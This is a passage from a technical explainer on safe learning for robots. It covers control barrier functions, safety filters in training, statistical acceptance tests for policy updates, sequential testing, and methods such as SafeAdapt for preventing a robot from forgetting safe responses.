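Their remedy compares each flight's score with the prediction. If the gap is larger than noise and uncertainty can plausibly explain, the drone returns to a backup controller, discards its old results and builds a new safe set. This method had no crashes in simulation or on the real drone. The simulation result is convincing, but the difference between zero crashes in ten real runs and two in ten could be due to chance. The method requires that the system detects every important change, that the drone survives the first flight after each one, and that the backup controller is safe under all conditions. A warehouse robot would need an equivalent backup, such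 as a slow, well-tested grip. Zhou and colleagues add that the safe region may have to shrink under drift, and that physical exploration must pause if no available trial has enough support.

### Checking each movement with a control barrier function

Safe exploration with a large network needs a rule that doesn't depend on the number of weights. A control barrier function *h* provides one by measuring how far the robot is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a walking robot near a pillar, *h* can be the clearance between them. The robot must satisfy

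*rate of change of h ≥ −α·h*

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The permitted speed of approach is therefore proportional to the remaining clearance, and it falls to zero at the boundary. A robot that starts on the safe side and always satisfies the condition never crosses.

A safety filter enforces the condition by changing the policy's proposed action as little as possible. Suppose *α* is 1 per second, the clearance is 0.5 m, and the policy proposes to walk towards the pillar at 0.8 m/s while moving sideways at 0.3 m/s. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

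This simple version assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it because of its speed or orientation. His barriers therefore subtract a learned correction from the clearance to account for how the robot moves. A barrier for a heavy humanoid needs a similar correction or a generous margin.

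### CBF-RL on a humanoid

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy in simulation with such a filter, then deploy the policy without it. During training the filter corrects unsafe actions, and two penalties reduce the policy's reward whenever it needs correcting. One is the amount by which the proposed action violates the barrier condition. The other grows with the difference between the proposed and corrected actions, up to a maximum of 1 before weighting.

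The researchers first tested the parts of this method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

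After the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The penalties accounted for most of the policy's safety without the filter, and the gap between 91.9% and 92.7% could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement: the combination achieved 91.7%, and the penalties alone 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters most if the training happens on a real machine.

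Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in 4,096 parallel simulations and transferred them to the real robot without further training. In one test, the robot located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when its speed command would have caused a collision. For stairs, the barrier was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the riser of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and movement. It climbed steps 30 cm high, as well as concrete stairs outdoors. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its foot on the 30 cm steps and stumbled.

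These hardware tests are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report the number of attempts and falls, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The tests show that a barrier used in training can improve a humanoid's behaviour on real stairs. They don't test safe exploration on hardware, because the humanoid did all its practice in simulation.

### What happens when the filter is removed

Training with the filter alone gave a poor result because the learner isn't penalized for dangerous proposals. If the policy proposes to approach the pillar at 0.8 m/s or at 2 m/s, the filter reduces either speed to 0.5 m/s and the robot receives the same reward. The learner therefore doesn't learn to prefer the slower proposal, and it may attribute the good outcome of the corrected movement to the dangerous one. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples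 of how to escape from one.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured the effect of removing a safety filter after training, using three simulated robots that crossed a space with four obstacles. Robots trained with a standard learning method and a filter had collisions in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. The researchers also retested the CBF-RL penalties. With one robot, collisions occurred in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that could not change speed instantly, they occurred in 23% to 67%. The retest used a different learning algorithm from the original, so it is not an exact replication, but it shows that success with one robot and a few obstacles doesn't carry over to several robots.

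Their own method makes two changes. The policy learns from the actions that the robots actually executed, not from the uncorrected proposals. The researchers also generate artificial near-collisions, calculate the filter's output for each, and train the policy to imitate it, so no robot has to enter those states. Robots trained this way that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average collision rate over those scenes would be about 0.17%. But when policies trained with three robots controlled sixteen, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes. In tests with real Crazyflie drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

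Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that, for robots that can change velocity instantly, if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than *ν*, then *h* never falls below −*ν*/*α*. With *α* at 1 per second and violations of at most 0.05 m/s, the robot can intrude at most 5 cm into its safety margin, however long it runs. But it is difficult to establish the maximum violation for every state the robot will meet.

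Developers have reasons to remove the filter. In the same study, a joint filter for twenty robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's position. The trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Yang and colleagues add that noisy position estimates make filters hard to run on real hardware.

Other recent work keeps the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the task policy and a learned filter run together after deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and calls this critical because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in the long run, a policy trained with a filter can perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints itself, so a permanent filter doesn't have to reduce performance.

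For a robot that continues to learn, keeping the filter is better, because an update that erases safe behavior from the policy leaves a separate filter unchanged. If the filter is itself a learned network, as in *FAITH*, retraining it is also an update and needs its own tests. The developer should record both the proposed and the executed actions because, as Zhou and colleagues warn, frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

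### Why a limit on average cost permits accidents

Some harms, such as a cracked mug, are hard to express as a distance from danger. For these, a developer can assign a cost to each violation and train the policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit:

*average total cost per attempt ≤ d*

Zhou and colleagues describe two examples. Constrained Policy Optimization, a training method from 2017, approximately keeps to such a limit when it updates the policy, and SafeVLA applies constrained learning to vision-language-action models.

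The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular accident. Suppose the cost is 1 for each injury or breakage and *d* is 0.005. If a hand enters the carton in only 1% of attempts, and no accidents happen in the others, the robot can hit the hand in half of those 1% and still stay within the limit.

A similar problem arises when harms differ in severity. If the limit applies to the average force above a safe level, a limit of 1 newton allows a barely noticeable excess in every attempt, or a single blow 1,000 newtons above the safe level in a thousand attempts. A developer can reduce the problem by setting a separate limit for attempts in which a hand is present, and by counting severe harm much more heavily. Even then, the limit controls only how often accidents happen. To stop the arm before it strikes a hand, the robot needs a constraint that applies at every step, such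 as a minimum distance between the two.

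## Learning algorithms that reject an update when the evidence is weak

A safety filter constrains each movement and a cost limit influences what a policy learns, but neither determines whether a newly trained policy should replace the current one. Some learning algorithms determine this by testing each candidate statistically. If the data don't show that the candidate is safe enough, the algorithm returns no policy and the robot keeps its current one. The safety guarantee applies to the algorithm, so it covers policies that haven't been trained yet.

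### A condition on the algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let *D* be the data, *a* the algorithm and *a(D)* the policy it returns. A function *g* measures harm and is above zero if the policy breaks the safety constraint. For the mug-packing robot, *g* could be the policy's true failure rate minus 1%. The algorithm must satisfy

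*Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ*

where *δ* is the accepted risk of error, often 0.05. The algorithm may also return "no solution found", which counts as meeting the constraint.

The guarantee means that if a developer repeated the data collection and training many times, at most a fraction *δ* of the repetitions would end with a policy that breaks the constraint. The fraction of accepted policies that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose training produces 1,000 candidates and all of them break the constraint. At *δ* = 0.05, the algorithm may accept about 50, all of them unsafe. If only 100 of the candidates are unsafe and the algorithm accepts half of the safe ones, it accepts about 450 safe policies and, on average, at most 5 unsafe ones. The test therefore doesn't make up for a training method that mostly produces unsafe policies.

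UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, gives two reasons why an algorithm needs to be able to return nothing. The constraint may be impossible to meet, or the user may demand high confidence but supply little data. It also points out that nobody can know which weights of a large network would cause a robot to hurt someone. But a user can usually recognise harm in a recording, so they only need to label past attempts as harmful or not. The framework doesn't cover harms that the user didn't think to define.

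### The candidate and the safety test

The framework grew out of a method that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh presented in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The method's only constraint is that performance must not fall below a level the user chooses, such as that of the current policy.

The algorithm puts one fifth of the recorded attempts into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to predict how well each policy it considers would perform and whether the policy would pass the test, given the number of attempts in the test set. Among the policies likely to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance as its only candidate. It then uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution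 found".

The split is necessary because a search through many policies can find one that passes the test by luck, as with ENPIRE's stopping rule. With the split, only one candidate is tested.

When data are scarce, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by mixing the candidate with the initial policy. In an equal mix, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest.

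### What the original experiments found

The 2015 experiments used a small grid world, a simulated car climbing out of a valley, and a system, based on real data from a large company, that chose advertisements for website visitors. The researchers set *δ* to 0.05 and compared three ways of calculating the confidence bound. The strictest makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In the car problem, it never changed the policy with data from 50 attempts, but it found an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the mixing was used. The other two methods make approximations that are usually reasonable but not strictly true, and the better of them found improvements with as few as 50 attempts.

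In repeated runs, the method accepted a worse policy in less than 0.6% of cases on the car problem and never on the other two. These rates are far below the permitted 5%, though the advertising result comes from only ten runs.

In the 2019 experiments, Seldonian algorithms had to limit specific harms. In one experiment, several algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. The standard algorithms tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the required 0.05 points.

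The other experiment is closer to a robot that learns in use. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the rule that sets insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. It could change the rule only if it was confident that low blood sugar would not become more common. Over 200 repetitions, it never made low blood sugar more common, and it improved the rule with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm penalized low blood sugar in its objective but still often returned rules that increased it, which shows that a penalty in the reward does not replace testing the resulting rule.

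The insulin constraint compares the new rule with the old one, which makes sense if the old one is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues caution that improving on an unsafe baseline is not enough, so a robot near people also needs an absolute limit.

### A bound from 1,000 trials

Both methods need a formula that converts test results into a confidence bound. One that the Seldonian framework uses is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent measurements between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the true rate of violations and *q* the rate observed in *n* trials. Then

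*Pr( p − q ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²)*

Setting the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solving for *t* gives

*upper bound on p = q + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )*

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 independent trials, observes violations in 1% of them, and sets *δ* to 0.05. The square root is 0.039, so the upper bound is about 4.9%. If the limit is 5%, the algorithm returns the policy. If the limit is 2%, it returns "no solution found", even though the observed rate is half the limit.

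When each trial is scored only as a success or a failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound from the first section is much tighter than Hoeffding's. With 10 failures in 1,000 trials it is about 1.7%, so the policy would pass at a limit of 2%. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of trials, so it doesn't shrink when failures are rare. Even after 1,000 trials without a failure it is 3.9%, compared with 0.3% from the formula for failure-free trials. However, Hoeffding's bound also works for graded measurements, such as the peak force on a mug as a fraction of the sensor's range. "No solution found" may therefore mean that the formula is loose, that there were too few trials or that the policy is unsafe, and the developer should find out which before discarding the candidate.

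### Judging a new policy from the old policy's logs

This calculation assumes that the candidate itself performed the 1,000 trials, which exposes equipment and perhaps people to an untested policy. An alternative is to estimate the candidate's failure rate from attempts the old policy has already made. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a way to put a confidence bound on such an estimate.

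Their estimate relies on importance weighting. Attempts that the new policy would make more often count for more, and attempts it would make less often count for less. The weight of an attempt is a product over all its steps:

*weight = product of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy)*

Suppose the mug-packing robot makes one decision per attempt. The old policy chose a fast grip 20% of the time and a slow grip 80%, while the new policy would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. Fast attempts get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and slow ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 1,000 logged attempts contain 20 breakages among 200 fast grips and 8 among 800 slow ones, the old policy's breakage rate is 2.8%. The new policy's estimated rate is (20 × 3 + 8 × 0.5)/1,000 = 6.4%, so engineers can see from the logs that it is worse before the robot uses it.

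But the estimate is less certain than one from a direct test. One breakage can now count as three, so Hoeffding's margin triples from 3.9 to 11.6 percentage points and the upper bound is 18%. If the new policy had made 1,000 attempts with the same breakage rate, the upper bound would be 10.3%.

When each attempt has many steps, the weights can become extreme. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 50 actions, the attempt gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such attempts dominate the result. The strictest bound in the 2015 experiments limits their influence by capping large values. The cap can only lower the estimate, which is cautious when estimating performance but would make the policy look safer than it is when estimating harm.

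Actions that the old policy never took create a similar problem. If the logs contain no attempts with a new grip, they can't show any breakages from it, and the weighted breakage rate is too low. A developer can instead estimate the share of attempts without a breakage. The cap and the missing attempts then lower this estimate, so the policy looks more dangerous than it is, rather than safer.

The method also needs the probability of each action, which many robot policies don't readily provide. A diffusion policy, for example, doesn't directly calculate how likely each of its movements was. For large policies, logs are therefore more useful for rejecting bad candidates early than for proving that a good one is safe.

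### One hundred updates in a row

A single test with *δ* = 0.05 gives one chance in twenty of accepting a bad candidate. For a series of tests, count how many times the algorithm accepts a policy that breaks the constraint. The chance that this count is at least 1 can't exceed its average value, and the average is the sum of the chances for the individual tests. With *k* tests,

*Pr(at least one bad acceptance) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ*

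This is the union bound, the rule that the first section used to add up the risk of accidents over a year.

For 100 tests at 0.05 the sum is 5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. If every candidate slightly exceeded the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The 2015 paper originally gave the total risk as at most 2*δ* for any number of updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *kδ*.

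The developer can keep the total risk at 5% over 100 updates by setting *δ* to 0.0005 for each. The table gives how much testing this requires if every test must show a failure rate below 1% and the robot makes no errors.

| Updates | Permitted error per test | Clean trials per test | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 757 | 75,700 |
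| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 986 | 986,000 |

Making the permitted error a hundred times smaller makes each test only about two and a half times as long. Hoeffding's bound behaves similarly. With 1,000 trials and 1% observed violations, the same reduction raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 7.2%, and bringing it back to 4.9% takes about 2,540 trials. Most of the total testing is due to the number of updates.

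If a robot has no planned last update, the developer can't divide the 5% equally among the updates. The developer can instead allow update number *k* an error probability of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because these amounts add up to 0.05 over an endless series. The required number of clean trials then keeps growing, but slowly, from 1,216 for the hundredth update to 1,673 for the thousandth.

### Bias from using the same tests again

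These calculations assume that the test trials did not influence the candidate. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed set of 300 starting layouts for the mugs, and a policy fails on six of them. The learning process trains on those failures, and the next policy passes all 300. The formula for clean trials then gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But if the training changed the robot's behaviour only in those six layouts, it still fails on about 2% of new ones.

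The dependence can also be indirect. In the 2015 method, the result of one test determines which policy collects the next data, and those data influence the next candidate. One version of the algorithm therefore discards its test set whenever it accepts a policy. Another keeps all the old test data, which Thomas and colleagues compare to choosing a hypothesis from data and then testing it on the same data. They recommend this version anyway, because they expect the bias to be small and the larger test set to be valuable. The low error rates in their experiments support this for small problems. A large network that receives detailed feedback from hundreds of tests could fit the test set much more closely, so applying the recommendation to robots would require new evidence.

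Zhou and colleagues ask for either fresh evidence or a statistical correction for the dependence created by reusing test data, citing Dwork and colleagues (2015). Dwork and colleagues' correction comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a published answer, usually by adding random noise. The developer learns roughly how well each candidate did, but too little to fit the particular test cases. Hiding the test from the learning process isn't enough, because even repeated pass or fail results gradually reveal what passes. If the developer can generate new layouts at random, running fresh trials is simpler.

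### Decline through approvals that are each "no worse"

A series of updates can make a system worse even if every test result is correct. Many acceptance rules allow a new version to be slightly worse than the current one, up to a set margin. If the margin is half a percentage point and each update raises the failure rate by that much, a robot that starts with a failure rate of 1% reaches 11% after 20 approved updates.

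A series of updates can each pass an approval test and still make a system worse overall, which drug researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this for diagnostic software. The approval rule allowed either sensitivity or specificity to fall by up to five points if the other rose. A simulated manufacturer proposed versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell. When the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

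Lowering *δ* would not have prevented this, because most of the loss came from changes that the rule was meant to allow. Feng and colleagues instead required each proposal to be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. This requirement let through about one update on average, and both measures stayed within about a point of their starting values.

Comparing proposals only with the original version can also let the system lose everything it has gained since then. In a simulation where proposals alternately improved and worsened, that rule ended at 74.9% on both measures, compared with 79.9% for a rule that compared proposals with all approved versions. But when every proposal was a large improvement, this stricter rule averaged about 75% accuracy over the run, compared with 79% when the simulated regulator approved everything.

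An absolute limit on a robot's harmful failures prevents this decline in safety, because the limit stays the same when the policy changes. The developer can compare success rate and speed with those of earlier policies, because small losses in these are tolerable as long as they don't add up.

### Tests that can stop early

A developer can save trials by using a sequential test, which lets them check the results after every trial and stop once they look convincing. *AnyRank* (2026) describes how choosing the stopping point from the results raises the rate of false positives unless the test corrects for it. A sequential test includes this correction, which an ordinary statistical test lacks.

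*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called STEP, for comparing two robot policies by success or failure. The developer sets the maximum number of trials and the permitted error in advance. STEP spreads that error over the possible stopping points and calculates, before the first trial, which combinations of successes are strong enough evidence to end the comparison. The table shows the number of trials per policy.

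| Task | Success rates | Trials available | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real robot) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill (real robot) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (real robot) | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill experiment compares one policy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and the others compare two policies. Large differences show up quickly, but 100 trials each were not enough for STEP or any other sequential test to distinguish success rates of 68% and 76%. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the other sequential tests.

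A year later, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to partial credit and other graded scores. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total *X* that starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

*new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))*

where *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the test sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, *X* doesn't grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The test can therefore declare the new policy better when *X* reaches 20, with an error of at most 5%, no matter how often the developer looks. With *ξ* fixed at 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, because 1.5^8 is 25.6.

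On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated attempts, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only success or failure. Partial credit helps because it distinguishes a robot that completes nine tenths of a task from one that never moves, while a success-or-failure score counts both as failures.

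These savings don't extend to proving that failures are rare. A developer can use the same construction to test one policy against a limit of 1%. The fastest version multiplies *X* by 1/0.99 after each clean trial and sets it to zero after a failure, so *X* reaches 20 after 299 clean trials, the same number a fixed test needs. A version that uses half the largest possible stake can continue after a failure, but it needs 595 clean trials, plus about 138 more for each failure. Early stopping saves time mainly on bad candidates. A policy that fails 10% of the time will on average have its first failure in the tenth trial, and the developer can reject it as soon as that failure occurs.

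### Are there enough trials, and do conditions hold still?

Robotics researchers may object that these guarantees suit websites, where data are plentiful and easy to collect, better than robots. Snyder and colleagues say that 10 to 60 trials per test setting is typical. If the allowed probability of a wrong bound is 0.0005, 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 14%, a limit too high for almost any use.

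How serious this objection is depends on the task and the failure limit. The automated drawer station from the first section could complete 757 trials in 21 hours. Testing a hundred updates would occupy it for 89 days, so it could test about two updates a week over a year. For tea making, 757 attempts would take 38 to 63 hours of robot time, which several robots could share. But a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires about 76,000 trials without a failure for each update. For harms that must be that rare, the objection is correct, and the developer has to rely on protections that don't change with the policy, such as limits on force and speed.

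The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if the world changes in ways the model doesn't include. In the medical simulations, the rule that had prevented gradual decline failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. Bad versions looked better when tested, so the final specificity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original version left unchanged.

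*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) assumes instead that conditions change at a limited speed. If no model's error rate can rise by more than *v* per period, old evidence loses its value gradually. For the mug-packing robot, a 1% bound on the error rate would rise to 2% after four weeks if *v* were 0.25 percentage points per week. Feng's algorithm adjusts how readily it approves updates according to the results so far, and it can also abstain from making a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The average loss is then guaranteed to stay below the loss for abstaining plus a chosen margin.

 

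A robot could abstain by handing the task to a person or a fallback controller. However, the limit applies to an average, so the robot can have a bad week and still meet it if enough good weeks surround it. Someone also has to justify *v* before the robot starts work. If a supplier changes its glaze overnight, mugs can become more slippery than any limit based on gradual change allows.

The objection therefore limits what a developer can claim, but it doesn't justify accepting updates on weaker evidence. If the algorithm returns "no solution found" because trials are scarce, the robot keeps a policy that has already passed a test, though that policy also needs retesting once conditions have changed. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approvals with a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, because no automatic rule they studied could control errors indefinitely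 and still approve good updates quickly. A warehouse robot that updates weekly would need such reviews far more often. If the trials for a weekly update cost too much, the developer can collect experience for a month and test one candidate instead of four.

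## Keeping safe behaviour through an update: SafeAdapt and tests of forgetting

The acceptance tests in the previous section count failures over a mix of ordinary attempts, so an update can pass them even if it has erased a response the robot rarely needs. Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through later training. It happens because all of a network's behaviours share the same weights, and training changes those weights to improve results on the current data. If no hand enters the carton in that data, training does not penalise a change that also stops the robot from backing away from one.

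Suppose a hand enters the carton once in 500 attempts, and the mug-packing robot always backs away. An update raises packing success from 90% to 94%, but the robot now fails to back away half the time. Even if the test counts every failure to back away as a failed attempt, these failures lower the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. About 55% of tests with 300 ordinary trials would include no hand.

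The developer can stage the situation with a dummy hand. Showing that the robot fails to back away at most 1% of the time then takes the usual 299 trials without a failure. Waiting for that many hands to appear in ordinary work would take about 150,000 attempts. Zhou and colleagues describe two systems, RPG and HarnessPAI, that retest earlier successful tasks before accepting a change, and developers could do the same with staged hazards. But testing only lets the developer reject an update after training has erased the response, so several researchers have looked for training methods that preserve it.

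### How much large robot models forget

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the model π0.5 on five tasks for a real robot arm, one after another, using 500 human demonstrations per task. They scored attempts from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Separate models, each trained on a single task, averaged 86.9. The model trained in sequence averaged 31.4 after its fifth task, scoring 85 on that task and between 0 and 32 on the four earlier ones.

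Experience replay, which mixes stored recordings of old tasks into the new training data, raised the average to 97.2. Storing just 2% of the recordings prevented almost all the forgetting. But 2% of 2,500 recordings is 50, and if a hand appears in one recording in 500, a random selection of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including a hand. A developer who relies on replay should therefore store every recording of a rare safe response.

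A common alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), needs no old recordings during training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

*loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]*

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight is important if small changes to it strongly affect the probabilities of the actions the policy took on the old task. In simulation, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that EWC helped little. On one set of ten tasks, the model π0 lost an average of 70 percentage points on earlier tasks when trained without protection, 61 with EWC and none with replay.

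Other evidence suggests that some robots forget much less. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large models in simulation by reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, and each update changed only a small set of added weights. Without replay or EWC, the models' success rate on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point. Robots that practise alone often train in a similar way, so they may forget less than the model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. But all three studies measured success on tasks that the robot had practised at length, so they don't show what happens to a response it has rarely used.

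### SafeAdapt: limits on how far each weight can move

EWC only penalises changes, so a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with hard limits in three steps.

The method first lists every safety-critical state along with its safe actions. A state is safety-critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. The developer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state.

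The second step gives each weight a permitted range centred on its old value:

*old weight − α ≤ new weight ≤ old weight + α*

Each weight has its own α, and together the ranges form a box around the old policy's weights. The algorithm makes the box as large as it can while keeping the most likely action in each listed state safe for every combination of weights inside it. Since it can't try every combination, it feeds ranges instead of single numbers through the network, layer by layer. This technique, interval bound propagation, gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of the safe actions.

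If a state has *M* safe actions, their total probability must exceed *M*/(*M* + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(*M* + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that. With one safe action, the threshold is one half. SafeAdapt applies the strictest threshold from the list to every state.

In the third step, the algorithm trains the policy on the new task with an ordinary method. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

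### An example with two states

Reduce the mug-packing robot to two states, a clear carton and a carton with a hand in it, and two actions, lowering the mug and backing away. Lowering the mug is unsafe only if a hand is in the carton, so the list has one entry. The policy has two weights, *a* and *b*:

*preference for backing away = a + b·h*

Here *h* is 1 if a hand is in the carton and 0 otherwise. The robot backs away if the result is positive and lowers the mug if it is negative. The old policy, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, is too cautious and backs away in both states.

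With a hand in the carton, the preference is 2. In the worst corner of the box, both weights are at their lower limits and the preference is 2 − α*ₐ* − α*ᵦ*, which must stay above zero. The largest box has both half-widths just under 1, so this example uses 0.95 for each. If the robot then trains on a packing line with no people nearby, the reward for packing pushes *a* down, while *b* doesn't change because *h* is always 0.

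| Policy | *a* | *b* | Carton clear | Hand in carton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5: backs away | 2.0: backs away |
| After ordinary training | −3.0 | 1.5 | −3.0: lowers mug | −1.5: lowers mug |
| After training inside the box | −0.45 | 1.5 | −0.45: lowers mug | 1.05: backs away |

The robot packs after either update, but after ordinary training it also lowers the mug onto a hand, even though no hand appeared in the training data.

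The box can also block useful learning. If the old weights had been *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, *a* could not have fallen below 0.55, and the robot would never have learned to pack. Weights of *a* = −0.45 and *b* = 3 would make it pack and still back away from a hand, but they lie outside the box.

### Results in two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small simulated worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples are in different places. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with ordinary, unprotected training, and averaged the results over ten runs.

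| World | Method | Critical states still safe | Old-task attempts without a violation | Reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Ordinary training | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Ordinary training | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
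| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, ordinary training produced a perfect score on the new task but made the agent unsafe in the old one, so a developer who tested only the new task would miss the problem. In Poisoned Apple, testing the old task as well would still miss it. Every attempt was free of violations, but on average the policy would have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of the critical states. The test attempts didn't pass through those states, but a robot that starts from a different position might.

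SafeAdapt preserved safe behaviour, but the agent did not always perform its tasks well. In Poisoned Apple, the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary training. In the larger Frozen Lake, it learned the new task less reliably than agents trained with the other methods.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that, for any weights inside the box, the policy's most likely action is safe in every listed state of the original task. This holds after every training step, wherever the robot starts and however it reaches the state. Because the guarantee is not statistical, a hundred updates inside the same box add no risk of losing a safe response in a listed state, whereas the tests in the previous section have to divide a permitted error among those updates.

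The guarantee doesn't cover new hazards. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent may fall into the new task's holes during and after training. The guarantee also doesn't cover states that the developer omitted or labelled wrongly. The old policy must already be safe in every listed state, or the method finds no box.

It applies only when the robot always takes its most likely action. Many learning methods instead sample actions according to their probabilities during practice. In the two-state example, the policy trained inside the box gives backing away a probability of 74% when a hand is present, so a robot that sampled its actions would lower the mug onto the hand about a quarter of the time. Practice near people would still need a safety filter or another limit on exploration.

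The main obstacle to using SafeAdapt on a large vision-language-action model is that it needs a finite list of states and actions, while a camera can record countless images of a hand in a carton. The calculated ranges also become looser with each layer of the network, which shrinks the box. The researchers tested networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, but no large model or real robot.

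A more realistic use would be a small network that takes a few coarse inputs, such as the distance to the nearest hand, and decides whether to continue, slow down or retreat. The developer could list those inputs in full and let the large model learn the rest. The list would still depend on the sensors that measure the distance.

### Less forgetting without fewer violations

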